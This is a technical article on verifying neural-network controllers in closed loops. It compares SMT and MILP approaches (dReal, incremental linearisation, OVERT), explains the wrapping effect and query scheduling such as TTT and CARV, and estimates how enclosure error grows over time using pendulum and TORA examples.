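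Each added constraint includes the interval on which it holds, in the form "if x is between l and u, then s is at least this line". Unlike a fixed enclosure, the method therefore does not require advance knowledge of which angles the pendulum can reach at each step.

The sine of a rational number is usually irrational, so the lines cannot pass exactly through the curve. Cimatti and colleagues draw tangents and secants to polynomials that provably lie above or below the sine at the candidate point. They determine the direction of the sine's curvature there from the sign of the angle after shifting it into the range from −π to π. Since π is irrational too, they represent it as a variable between 333/106 and 355/113 and tighten these bounds if necessary.

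Irrational values also make it hard to confirm a solution. The method computes a small interval that contains the true sine and checks whether the candidate works for every value in that interval. If it does, a true solution exists, even though the solver cannot write it exactly. Otherwise, the method increases the precision and continues. The general problem is undecidable, so the method may run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

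### Searching boxes up to a tolerance

The solver dReal uses no line segments at all. It relies on a weaker notion of satisfiability that Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define for a positive tolerance δ. They first write all constraints as equations of the form f(x) = 0, using extra variables for inequalities. The weakened problem requires only |f(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

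- "unsat" means that the original problem has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the weakened problem has a solution.

Both statements can be true at once, in which case the solver may return either. With this relaxation and bounded variables, problems that contain sines become decidable. The problems are NP-complete for common functions such as the sine and exponential, under a technical limit on how the formulas are built.

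The solver searches over boxes of possible values. It uses interval arithmetic to remove parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and splits the box when it can remove no more. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, the left side lies between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero, so the solver discards that half. It returns "unsat" when no boxes remain and "δ-sat" when it reaches a sufficiently small box that it cannot rule out.

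In the pendulum example, the true next velocity exceeds the threshold of 0.018 by about 0.00024. With δ = 0.001, the solver may report "δ-sat", because a change of that size would make the pendulum unsafe. With δ = 0.00001, the allowed errors are too small to make it unsafe, so a δ-complete solver has to return "unsat".

Gao and colleagues argue that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny perturbation can make it unsafe. This is reasonable for one step, but in a query over 25 steps the perturbation can affect every equation at every step, and an unstable plant can amplify it. A "δ-sat" answer then shows that the system is sensitive to small errors throughout the trajectory, and these errors together may be a stronger disturbance than the user had in mind.

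### What the verdicts guarantee

If the solver is correct, an UNSAT answer from any of the three approaches proves that the discrete-time model has no violation. The meaning of any other answer depends on the approach.

| Approach | If the answer is not UNSAT |
|---|---|
| Fixed enclosure with Marabou | SAT gives a trajectory of the relaxed system, which may be spurious |
| Incremental linearisation | SAT proves that a true violation exists; the method may also stop without an answer |
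| dReal | "δ-sat" proves that a violation exists if every equation may be off by up to δ |

*MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) likewise notes that dReal can return only these two answers. dReal therefore cannot confirm a violation in the exact model.

Cimatti and colleagues compared the approaches on 887 bounded-time problems from hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. With a limit of 1000 seconds per problem, their solver proved 553 problems unsatisfiable and 72 satisfiable. dReal proved 392 unsatisfiable and reported 281 as possibly satisfiable. Other solvers showed that 67 of those 281 were satisfiable and 23 were unsatisfiable.

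Line segments may help because they follow the slope of a function, whereas interval propagation bounds it with constants. But which solver does better depends on the problems. On 944 problems supplied with dReal, dReal proved 102 unsatisfiable, while incremental linearisation settled 71. Many of these problems contain functions that the newer incremental linearisation solver had to rewrite in terms of sines and exponentials.

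### OVERT's comparisons with Reluplex and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues first prototyped their method with Reluplex and found the MILP version faster. They give no running times, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The OVERT paper reports times for dReal, using a program that translated the paper's problems into dReal's input format. Each problem had a 12-hour limit. OVERT's own times are for a MILP with a constant objective, which only searches for a violation.

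| Problem | Steps | dReal | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, two hidden layers of 25 units | 25 | No result in 12 hours | 77 s |
| TORA, three hidden layers of 25 units | 15 | 12,655 s | 79 s |

OVERT was about 160 times as fast as dReal on TORA and at least 560 times as fast on the pendulum. The results support the paper's conclusion that a general nonlinear solver such as dReal does not scale to neural networks. They provide much less evidence about the best way to handle the sine, because the ReLUs could account for most of dReal's time. The full pendulum query contains 1250 ReLUs and 25 sines, and the full TORA query contains 1125 ReLUs and 15 sines.

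The experiment also did not test incremental linearisation. Sidrane and colleagues expect tools that use it to struggle too, because they would expand every ReLU into a disjunction at the start instead of splitting it when needed. This is plausible, but it concerns how those tools treat networks, not their use of tangents and secants. Marabou already uses incremental linearisation for sigmoid and tanh, and Wu and colleagues say the module could be extended to other activation functions. Extending it to the sine would let Marabou add segments on demand while splitting ReLUs lazily.

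The comparison is from 2021 and covers two problems with small controllers. The Reluplex result is also dated. On a set of 745 network queries, Wu and colleagues found that Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Some of these queries test whether a robot controller can enter an infinite loop, so they contain several copies of the controller linked by the robot's movement. On at least eight such queries, the early version reached its one-hour limit, while Marabou 2.0 proved within 14 minutes that no loop existed. Modern SMT solvers can therefore handle some closed-loop problems, but these results do not show how well they would handle an enclosure of a nonlinear plant.

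### Recent results and the choice of solver

Recent SMT work on nonlinear closed loops often checks a certificate instead of unrolling the loop. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses an SMT solver to verify a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory and so shows that the system settles down. The check excludes a small ball around the target state, which needs a separate argument. According to the paper, interval-based solvers are prone to failure near the edge of this ball. The required rate of decrease is small there, which probably leaves little room for interval arithmetic error.

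*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses a related task, verifying neural barrier functions, without SMT. A barrier function marks out a set of states that the system can never leave. The paper bounds the nonlinear terms with linear functions and passes these bounds through the network, as CROWN does. It reports better results than existing SMT-based tools and handles much larger networks.

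For unrolled loops, Akinwande and colleagues (2026) compare their tool CLIPPER with two MILP tools and three reachability tools, but not with an SMT solver. Like incremental linearisation, CLIPPER refines the enclosure during the search. It splits either a neuron or a state variable's range, whichever it estimates will improve the bound more. None of these papers times a current SMT solver against a MILP solver on an unrolled nonlinear loop, so the choice of MILP in OVERT has not been tested with current solvers.

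MILP is still better suited to the common task of computing a box around the next reachable set. This requires the smallest and largest value of every state variable, which a MILP solver finds directly. An SMT solver would have to search for each limit with a series of yes-or-no queries. Narrowing one limit from a range of width 1 to a width of 0.001 takes ten queries, so the pendulum's four limits would take 40 queries per step instead of four MILPs. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which computes the states that can lead to a given set, adopts OVERT's encoding partly because it allows global optima to be found.

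SMT is a better fit when the property contains many alternatives, as in the car's goal-reaching query, or when only a yes-or-no answer matters. A fixed enclosure still needs a domain at each step, but a MILP solver or a bound-propagation method can compute these domains before the SMT solver runs the final query. Users also don't have to commit to one solver in advance, because Marabou has an optional mode that tightens the bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. Wu and colleagues added this mode because the two solvers often do well on different problems.

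## Unrolling the loop over time

The one-step program for the pendulum bounds the state after a single step, but the safety property covers 25 steps. A solver can cover all 25 by bounding the state with a box at each step, by linking copies of the loop in one large program, or by combining these methods. If we only need to know whether the property holds, the solver can also search directly for an unsafe trajectory without computing a reachable set.

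### One-step and multi-step queries

A one-step query turns a box around the current reachable set into a box around the next one, and the next query starts from that new box. This is called concrete reachability because every step ends in explicit numbers. The pendulum needs four small optimization programs per step, or 100 for 25 steps.

A multi-step query puts several copies of the loop into one program and bounds only the last state. The literature calls this symbolic reachability. For the one-unit controller from the MILP section, whose torque is −r, two steps look like this:

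angle₁ = angle₀ + 0.1 velocity₀

velocity₁ = velocity₀ + 0.2s₀ − 0.8r₀

angle₂ = angle₁ + 0.1 velocity₁

velocity₂ = velocity₁ + 0.2s₁ − 0.8r₁

Each copy has its own enclosure of the sine and its own ReLU constraints. The initial box restricts only angle₀ and velocity₀, and the solver minimises and maximises angle₂ and velocity₂. (In the two-step program that Akinwande and colleagues print for OvertPoly, the equation linking the copies lacks the factor for the time step.)

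The table compares the results for step 2. It uses the exact sine, so boxing is the only source of error.

| Query | Angle at step 2 | Velocity at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, from the box at step 1 | 1.017 to 1.257 | 0.205 to 0.402 |
| Two-step, from the initial box | 1.017 to 1.243 | 0.217 to 0.388 |

The two-step ranges are exact, while the one-step box is 22% larger in area. The box at step 1 has angles from 1 to 1.22 and velocities from 0.168 to 0.368, and it includes states that the pendulum cannot reach, such as the largest angle together with the largest velocity. To reach angle 1.22, the pendulum has to start at angle 1.2 and velocity 0.2, which leads to a velocity of only 0.226. To reach velocity 0.368, it has to start at angle 1.

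### The wrapping effect

The wrapping effect is the growth in error that comes from replacing the reachable set with a simple shape at every step. The standard example is a rotating square. Take the square with x and y between −1 and 1, and let each step turn it by 45 degrees:

next x = 0.707 (x − y)

next y = 0.707 (x + y)

After a 45° turn, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long. If we replace the set with its box after every step, the sides grow by this factor each time. After ten steps they are 2⁵ = 32 times as long, although the true square has kept its size. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses the same example with a square of width 0.1. Eight turns bring the true square back to where it started, while the boxed version has a width of 1.6.

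A two-step query avoids the growth because it keeps the equations that link the steps. Substituting the first step into the second gives x₂ = −y₀, which lies between −1 and 1. With two one-step queries, the second uses only the separate ranges of x₁ and y₁, each from −1.41 to 1.41, and gives a range of −2 to 2 for x₂. This range is too wide because x₁ and y₁ cannot reach their extremes together. For example, x₁ is 1.41 only at the corner x₀ = 1, y₀ = −1, where y₁ is 0.

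For linear steps, boxing after every step loosens the bounds exactly when positive and negative terms cancel in the product of the step matrices. A step with matrix T turns the half-widths r of a box into |T| r, where |T| contains the absolute values of the entries. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows that repeated boxing multiplies these absolute matrices together, whereas the box around the true set depends on the absolute value of the product. If every entry is non-negative, nothing cancels and one-step boxes are as tight as any box can be. This may be why Sidrane and colleagues saw only modest gains from long queries on their adaptive cruise control problem, where the equations for the car in front have almost no negative coefficients.

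One-step queries work less well for the pendulum. Its next angle is angle + 0.1 velocity, so each query widens the angle range by 0.1 times the width of the velocity range. The angle range can therefore never shrink, however well the controller works. Suppose the torque is −angle − 0.5 velocity and the pendulum is close to upright, where the sine is nearly equal to the angle. The next velocity is then −0.6 angle + 0.6 velocity, and every trajectory spirals in towards upright. Starting from angles and velocities within 0.1 of zero, ten one-step queries bound the final angle to within 0.29 of upright, while one ten-step query bounds it to within 0.024.

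*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) notes that the computed set may grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the exact set stays small. This wrapping effect also shows up in current tools. CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as boxes, and on the unicycle benchmark it took 79.1 seconds, compared with 13.3 seconds for CORA, whose sets can have slanted sides. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably because the set rotates as the car turns, so CLIPPER has to split the problem more often to compensate.

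### Every copy needs a domain

A multi-step query still needs boxes, because the enclosure in each copy needs a domain. OVERT takes these domains from one-step queries. For example, the third copy of the pendulum uses the one-step range of angles at step 2, 1.017 to 1.257.

The wrapping effect therefore still affects the multi-step query, through the boxes used to build the sine bounds. The query encodes how the angle and velocity depend on each other, but its sine bounds cover too wide a range. With a fixed number of segments, doubling the range makes the gap between the bounds roughly four times as large. The limits on the ReLU inputs come from the same boxes, so they are also too wide, and the solver has to branch more.

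One remedy is to rebuild the enclosures on the tighter sets and solve again. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) does this for backward analysis, which computes the states that can lead into a given set. Repeating the cycle reduced the volume of the sets by a factor of about 3.5 on the car problem and about 200 on a six-variable aircraft problem, but it took longer, in one case 1898 seconds instead of 61. OVERT's forward algorithm encloses each step only once. CLIPPER rebuilds enclosures when it splits the set at an intermediate step, rerunning the one-step queries from each part so that later steps get narrower domains.

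### OVERT's mixed algorithm

Long queries are tight but slow, because every step adds another copy of the controller. A ten-step query for S2, the pendulum with two hidden layers of 50 units, contains 1000 ReLUs. Sidrane and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds, which they call the hybrid-symbolic approach. The user supplies the transition function, the initial set and a list of interval lengths, such as 10, 10, 5. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

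1. Set the start box and the current box to the initial set, and create an empty list of reachable sets and an empty list of enclosures.
2. Take the next length n from the user's list.
3. Do the following n − 1 times: enclose the dynamics on the current box, store the enclosure, run a one-step query, store the resulting box and make it the current box.
4. Enclose the dynamics on the current box once more, which completes the set of n enclosures.
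5. Run an n-step query from the start box, using these enclosures, and store the result.
6. Make the result both the start box and the current box, and return to line 2 until the list is finished.
7. Return all the stored sets.

With the list 10, 10, 5, the algorithm runs one-step queries for steps 1 to 9 and then a ten-step query from the initial set to step 10. The tight box at step 10 replaces the loose one, and the one-step queries continue from there. In total there are 22 one-step queries, two ten-step queries and one five-step query. (The printed algorithm never empties the list of enclosures between intervals. An implementation has to use only the latest n, because the older ones hold on different domains.)

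Sidrane and colleagues used this schedule on both pendulum controllers. On S2, one-step queries alone took less than 4 minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167. The mixed schedule proved it in just under 12 minutes. Most of the extra time must come from the three long queries, since the two runs are otherwise nearly the same.

The larger problems required shorter intervals. For TORA and the car, a long query ran every five steps, and the improvement over one-step boxes was smaller than for the pendulum.

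### Searching for a violation directly

A feasibility query contains the negated property, as in the SMT section, but OVERT gives it to a MILP solver. OVERT runs one such query per step, always from the initial set:

1. Enclose the dynamics on the current box.
2. Search for a trajectory that starts in the initial set and is unsafe at step t.
3. If there is one, stop and report it. It may be spurious.
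4. If there is none, run a one-step query to get the domain for the next step, and continue with step t + 1.

This approach uses boxes only as domains for the enclosures, so it loses less precision than the mixture. It was also faster on the problems Sidrane and colleagues tested. It took 77 seconds instead of 99 on the small pendulum controller, and 79 seconds instead of 232 on the small TORA controller.

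The difference was far larger on T3, the TORA problem with three hidden layers of 100 units. Computing the reachable sets took a little over 18 hours, and the feasibility queries took less than 9 minutes. The number of ReLUs does not explain the difference, because the longest feasibility query covers 15 steps and 4500 ReLUs, while the longest reachable-set query covers only five steps and 1500 ReLUs.

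Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers make the optimisation hard, but they did not test this. A reachable-set query also computes more than the proof needs. It finds the extreme values of all four state variables, which takes eight optimisation problems, each solved to a small tolerance. The property only requires that the cart's position stay between −2 and 2, which a rough bound may establish early.

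Sidrane and colleagues recommend feasibility queries when the sets are not needed. The sets are useful for checking several properties, because each new property only has to be compared with the stored boxes, whereas the feasibility approach has to start again. For long horizons, the OVERT paper also describes a version that occasionally computes a multi-step box and restarts the feasibility queries from it, though none of the experiments needed it.

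### Choosing the schedule automatically

In the mixed algorithm, the user chooses the intervals. Sidrane calls such hand-tuned schedules impractical in her slides, *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*. Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice in *TTT*. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases.

In the search phase, the algorithm runs queries from the initial set over one step, then two, then three and so on, to find how many steps the solver can handle in one query. These queries also give tight sets for the early steps, where an error would have the most time to grow. In the jump phase, the algorithm covers the remaining steps with queries of roughly that maximum length, each starting from the box where the previous one ended.

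To decide when to switch, the algorithm tracks e, the highest average time per step of any query so far. After a query over k of the n steps, one more search query would take about (k + 1)e, and the jumps over the remaining steps would take about (n − k − 1)e. These add up to ne, so the search continues as long as ne is less than the remaining time budget.

The algorithm assumes that solving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the worst case it grows exponentially, so the next query can take far longer than predicted. The algorithm therefore gives the solver a time limit. If the solver reaches the limit, the algorithm uses the bound proved so far, which is valid but looser, and makes the next jumps shorter. If there is no finite bound yet, or the gap between the proved bound and the best solution found exceeds 50%, the solver gets more time, so the total time can still exceed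 the budget.

Sidrane and Tumova compared the algorithm with OVERT's hand-tuned schedules on four problems. They measured error by dividing the total volume of the computed sets by the total volume of boxes around a million simulated trajectories, so a perfect result would be close to 1. The table shows the two car problems, whose controllers have 100 and 200 units.

| Method | Time, 100 units | Error, 100 units | Time, 200 units | Error, 200 units |
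|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step queries | 10.3 s | 37.7 | 11.1 s | 37.9 |
| Hand-tuned mixture | 400 s | 4.90 | 378 s | 5.29 |
| *TTT* | 117 s | 3.89 | 131 s | 4.43 |

These are reductions of 70.8% and 65.2%, with less error in both cases. On the small pendulum controller, the algorithm took 20.9% less time and again had less error. On the small TORA controller, it took 24% less time with about the same error (1.2% more by volume).

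These figures somewhat favour the algorithm. Sidrane and Tumova ran it with many budgets and picked a run that matched the hand-tuned error in less time. A user does not know the right budget in advance, and a larger one does not guarantee tighter sets. But the hand-tuned schedules had a similar advantage, since their times exclude the earlier trial runs they relied on.

Schedules are still sometimes set by hand. In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues cover the first 47 of the car's 50 steps with four ten-step runs and one seven-step run, and the last three with backward analysis. Compared with forward analysis alone, this cut the time to check a single property by a factor of 4 to 8. On TORA, adding backward analysis made the check about three to five times slower.

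### Long queries only where a box is too loose

*TTT* is designed to make all the sets tight, but a loose box is acceptable if it stays clear of the unsafe region. Rober and How (2024) use this observation in their algorithm, CARV, presented in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*. CARV runs one-step queries until a box touches the unsafe region, and only then recomputes that box with a multi-step query. If the recomputed box is safe, the one-step queries continue from there.

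CARV proved a simple linear system safe over 30 steps in 3.1 seconds, and a ground robot that has to avoid two obstacles safe over 52 steps in 9.3 seconds. A mixture with a fixed schedule took about as long but proved neither safe. Multi-step queries alone proved the linear system safe in 29 seconds but ran out of memory on the robot. Splitting the initial set into 648 parts proved the robot safe but took 540 seconds. All of these runs used CROWN's linear bounds instead of a MILP solver, so the fixed schedule might do better with OVERT's tighter queries.

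CLIPPER follows a similar policy. One-step queries are its default, and it tightens only the steps at which the check fails.

### A schedule for 25 steps

The linear pendulum from the wrapping example is simple enough to compare schedules by hand. The angle and velocity start within 0.1 of zero, the controller applies the torque −angle − 0.5 velocity, and the angle has to stay above −0.2167 for 25 steps. Suppose that a query over k steps takes 0.5k² seconds, including the one-step queries in between, and that the budget is 120 seconds. The search phase of *TTT* then runs as follows:

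| Steps in the query | Time | Budget left | 25 × time per step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 119.5 s | 12.5 s | Search |
| 2 | 2 s | 117.5 s | 25 s | Search |
| 3 | 4.5 s | 113 s | 37.5 s | Search |
| 4 | 8 s | 105 s | 50 s | Search |
| 5 | 12.5 s | 92.5 s | 62.5 s | Search |
| 6 | 18 s | 74.5 s | 75 s | Jump |

After the fifth query, the algorithm's linear estimate for the sixth is 6 × 2.5 = 15 seconds, but the sixth takes 18, an error of 3 seconds.

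Nineteen steps remain. Jumps of six steps would need four queries, with only one step in the last jump. The algorithm evens them out by dividing 19 by 4 and rounding up, which gives jumps of 5, 5, 5 and 4 steps. They end at steps 11, 16, 21 and 25 and take 45.5 seconds, so the whole run takes 91 seconds.

| Schedule | Time | Widest angle range at any step | Angle range at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
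| One-step queries only | 12.5 s | ±1.52 | ±1.52 |
| OVERT's intervals of 10, 10 and 5 | 112.5 s | ±0.26 | ±0.011 |
| *TTT*: search to step 6, then four jumps | 91 s | ±0.12 | ±0.055 |
| A query from the initial set for every step | 46 min | ±0.11 | ±0.0013 |

OVERT's intervals give a tighter set at step 25 than *TTT* because they box the set fewer times between long queries. But the property has to hold at every step, and the sets between the long queries come from one-step queries. At steps 8 and 9 these boxes extend to −0.23 and −0.26, so OVERT's schedule cannot prove the property, while the *TTT* schedule can. Adding eight-step and nine-step queries from the initial set would fix this but take another 72.5 seconds. In the real pendulum problem, which starts at angles between 1 and 1.2, the same intervals were sufficient without extra queries.

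## Estimating how enclosure error grows

The linear pendulum used to compare schedules has no nonlinear function, so boxing caused every loose range. When the dynamics include a sine, its enclosure also adds error at every step, which the plant and controller carry into later steps. A rough estimate of the total error shows whether a planned enclosure is likely to be tight enough, and which part of it to improve if the proof fails.

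### Errors in nested functions

Glunt and colleagues bound the error in a formula f(g(x)) when a straight line replaces f and some approximation replaces g. Let τ be the largest error of the line, a its slope, and ε the largest error in g. The total error has two parts:

1. The line receives an input that is off by up to ε, which changes its output by at most |a| ε.
2. Even with the correct input, the line differs from f by at most τ.

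The total error is therefore at most τ + |a| ε. The same reasoning applies to enclosures, with the gap in place of τ. If f has several inputs, each one adds the magnitude of its slope times its error.

One example is (sin(1/x))² for x between 1 and 3. A chain of secants replaces 1/x, and a single secant replaces each of the sine and square functions.

| Function | Approximation | Its own error | Total error so far |
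|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x | chain of secants | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| sine | 0.771w + 0.0701 | 0.0342 | 0.0342 + 0.771 × 0.05 = 0.0728 |
| square | 1.170w − 0.2753 | 0.0661 | 0.0661 + 1.170 × 0.07275 = 0.1512 |

The true function ranges only from 0.107 to 0.708, so a band that extends 0.1512 to either side is about half as wide as that range. Glunt and colleagues call these bounds "quite conservative" and attribute this to using single lines.

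Ignoring the signs of the errors also makes the estimate much too large here. The secants of 1/x and of the square lie above their curves, while the secant of the sine lies below, so the errors partly cancel. Substituting one line into the other gives 0.902 times the approximation of 1/x, minus 0.193. If 1/x were exact, this would be within 0.030 of the true function, and the error in 1/x adds at most 0.902 × 0.05 = 0.045. The real error is therefore at most 0.075, half of the estimate.

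### A bound in the tolerances alone

The slope a is known only after the approximation is built, so the largest slope of f is more convenient for planning. Glunt and colleagues justify using it with the mean value theorem, since a secant has the same slope as the curve at some point between its endpoints. A shorter argument gives the same bound for any approximation whose domain includes the perturbed inputs. An input error of ε changes f by at most its largest slope times ε, and the approximation adds at most τ.

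(Their version with the slopes of the segments also needs a continuous chain, which the printed proof does not mention. A staircase has slope zero everywhere, but a small input error can still move its output by a whole step. OVERT's chains are continuous.)

With a tolerance of 0.01 for each of the three functions, the slopes of the segments give a total of 0.0391. The slopes of the true functions give slightly more:

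0.01 + 1.683 × 0.01 + 1.683 × 0.945 × 0.01 = 0.0427

Here 1.683 is the largest slope of the square, and 0.945 is the largest slope of the sine. The error bound is a weighted sum of the tolerances, with weights of 1 for the square, 1.68 for the sine and 1.59 for 1/x. Tightening the sine's tolerance by 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.0017, more than the same change to either of the other tolerances would.

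### Adding up the steps

The bound extends to an unrolled loop because the loop applies the same function repeatedly. Glunt and colleagues give no example over time and leave reachability to future work, but the calculation is short.

Take a true trajectory and a relaxed one that start in the same state, and let eₜ be the largest distance between them after t steps. Suppose that one step of the true closed loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and that the enclosure can shift the next state by at most τ. Then

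eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + τ

Since e₀ is zero, the error after one step is at most τ, after two steps at most Lτ + τ, and after T steps at most

τ (1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = τ (L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is Tτ.

| L | Error after 25 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.3τ | 9.9τ |
| 1 | 25τ | 50τ |
| 1.1 | 98τ | 1164τ |

When L is below 1, errors from earlier steps shrink and the total never exceeds τ/(1 − L), which is 10τ in the first row. When L is above 1, the earliest errors contribute the most. For L = 1.1, the first five steps account for 42% of the error at step 25. This supports the decision in *TTT* to use its long queries from the initial set on the early steps.

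### Three estimates for the pendulum

The velocity update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so a gap of 0.05 shifts the next velocity by up to 0.01. The angle update multiplies that shift by 0.1, which moves the angle by up to 0.001 one step later.

What happens next depends on the controller. Take the linear controller from the wrapping example, with torque −angle − 0.5 velocity, and assume that the pendulum stays close to upright. The errors then follow almost the same rule as the state:

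next angle error = angle error + 0.1 velocity error

next velocity error = −0.6 angle error + 0.6 velocity error + 0.2 (error in the sine)

The recurrence uses a single L for both variables. If distance is defined as the larger of the two errors, L is 1.2, because the velocity error can be as large as 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 times the previous distance. A more careful estimate tracks the two errors separately but treats every coefficient as positive, and the most careful one keeps the minus sign.

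| Estimate | Angle error after 25 steps | With a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, L = 1.2 | 94 × gap | 4.7 radians |
| Separate errors, all coefficients positive | 3.9 × gap | 0.20 radians |
| Separate errors, signs kept | 0.35 × gap | 0.017 radians |

The first estimate is useless for a property with a limit of −0.2167 radians. It predicts rapid growth although this controller damps every disturbance.

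The other two estimates correspond to actual queries. One-step queries give the second estimate, because each box discards the relation between the angle error and the velocity error. A 25-step query gives the third. The wrapping effect therefore enlarges the enclosure's error, here by a factor of 11, as well as the uncertainty about the initial state.

### Wider sets loosen the enclosure

All these estimates assume a constant gap. But each OVERT enclosure must cover the current box, so with a fixed number of segments the gap grows with the square of the set's width, and the larger gap widens the next set. Sidrane and colleagues note that even a small initial set can grow this way over a long horizon, and that a wider set also involves more of the network's activation patterns.

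A model with a single variable shows how this feedback behaves. It is an illustration and does not describe a particular plant. Let w be the width of the current set, and let the true closed loop multiply this width by L. With n equal segments and curvature of at most M, the M h²/8 bound limits the gap on each side to M w²/(8n²). If the update multiplies the curved function by k, the two sides together give

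wₜ₊₁ = L wₜ + k M wₜ²/(4n²)

For L below 1, the width shrinks as long as the second term is smaller than (1 − L) wₜ, which means as long as wₜ is below

4n² (1 − L)/(k M)

Above this threshold, the width grows at every step, although the true set shrinks. With L = 0.95, k = 0.2 (as in the pendulum), and M = 1, the threshold is 1 for one segment and 4 for two segments. The table shows the width after 25 steps.

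| Initial width | Exact function | One segment | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | Above 90 by step 17 | 0.88 |

A second segment makes almost no difference for the narrow set, but without it the computation for the widest set is useless. A computed set just below the threshold is also a problem because it shrinks far more slowly than the true set.

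The runaway growth in the last row would eventually level off for a sine, because the sine stays between −1 and 1 and can widen the velocity range by at most 0.4 per step, however loose its enclosure is. Functions such as x² have no such limit. If L is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and adding segments only slows the growth.

Splitting the initial set avoids the feedback without adding segments. With four parts of width 0.5, each part is well below the one-segment threshold of 1. Sidrane and colleagues obtained tighter sets in preliminary trials of splitting. They did not study its effect on running time in detail, but the parts are independent and can be analyzed in parallel.

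A fixed enclosure also avoids the feedback. Siefert and colleagues build one enclosure on a domain that the user chooses and reuse it at every step. In one example, they approximate the sine from −4 to 4 with 20 equal segments, which limits the error to 0.02 for any reachable set inside that domain. This bound does not shrink when the set is narrow, whereas a single new segment fitted to a range of width 0.2 has an error of at most 0.005. Reusing one enclosure can also split the reachable set into exponentially many convex pieces as it crosses segment boundaries. Siefert and colleagues avoid storing these pieces separately by representing the set with 0/1 variables, and the size of this representation grows linearly with the number of steps.

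### What a pessimistic estimate is good for

The recurrence assumes the steepest slope, the widest gap and the least favourable sign at every step. A real trajectory rarely meets all three conditions at once, and in many cases no trajectory can meet them.

The composition bound also does not account for variables shared between parts of a formula. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(x) + sin(x)². A simple rewriting program introduces a separate variable for each appearance of sin(x), so the two variables can take different values for the same x. The paper's improved program detects the duplicate and keeps one variable.

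Both encodings use a tolerance of 0.1 for the sine and 0.01 for the square. Where sin(x) is −0.5, the result can be off by 0.22 with two variables for the sine but only by 0.02 with one, because raising the sine there lowers its square by almost the same amount. The composition bound is 0.23 in both cases, so it does not reflect how much removing the duplicate variable tightens the solver's answer.

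The bound was closer to the actual error on a larger formula. Glunt and colleagues (2024) approximated the combined strength of four signals on a square region, which takes 12 nonlinear functions of one variable. They chose the tolerances that minimised the bound with 163 breakpoints. The resulting bound was 0.4453, about 35% above the actual error of about 0.33. With 163 evenly spaced breakpoints, the actual error was about 0.60, so minimising the bound reduced the actual error by about 45%.

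Such estimates are mainly useful for comparing two designs. They are more reliable for this than for predicting the error of either one, as long as they overestimate both by a similar factor. If every true trajectory stays further from the unsafe region than the estimated error, a multi-step query without intermediate boxes must succeed, given enough time. The query may still succeed if the estimate is larger than that margin.

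### Growth in practice

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the code from the OVERT paper, to measure how the volume of the final reachable set depends on the way a tool encloses the plant. Both tools start from the same bounds on functions of one variable but combine them differently.

| Benchmark | Steps | OVERTVerify volume | OvertPoly volume | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
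| Pendulum | 20 | 0.0524 | 0.0527 | 0.5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 0.0132 | 0.0134 | 1.5% |
| TORA | 20 | 0.643 | 0.666 | 3.5% |
| Unicycle | 50 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 59% |

The unicycle is the only one of the four whose equations multiply two state variables, which suggests that the treatment of products causes most of the difference. The 59% corresponds to sides about 12% longer, but OvertPoly took 66 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

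A harder test used the attitude control benchmark, a simplified aircraft with three orientation variables and three angular velocities. Its equations multiply several of these variables together. The original controller has sigmoid units, which OvertPoly does not support, so Akinwande and colleagues trained a ReLU controller with twice as many units per hidden layer. They ran both tools on queries of 1 to 20 steps and recorded the cumulative time and volume.

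At a depth of 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude tighter than OvertPoly's. But OVERTVerify passed three hours at a depth of only three steps, while OvertPoly was still below three hours at 20. With a normal time limit, OVERTVerify would have returned no result for most of these depths. (The paper describes OvertPoly as consistently faster from depth 4, but these figures put it ahead at depth 3 already.)

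A small error per step can produce a difference of several orders of magnitude in volume. In six dimensions, a factor of 1000 in volume means sides about 3.2 times as long. An additional 6% growth in side length per step produces that factor of 3.2 over 20 steps.

OvertPoly's interval products could cause such growth, because their gap shrinks only in proportion to the width of the cells. In the one-variable model, such a gap adds a constant to L, so errors compound however narrow the set is. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiment did not vary the product rule.

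The controller can matter even more than the enclosure. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new controller, also with 500 units, and kept the plant, the initial set and the number of steps the same. OvertPoly's final volume rose from 0.0000156 to 36, a factor of more than two million. On TORA, a retrained controller reduced the volume by a factor of 360. The volumes alone are not enough to determine whether the true trajectories spread out more or the controller amplified the errors.

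### Finding the source of a loose set

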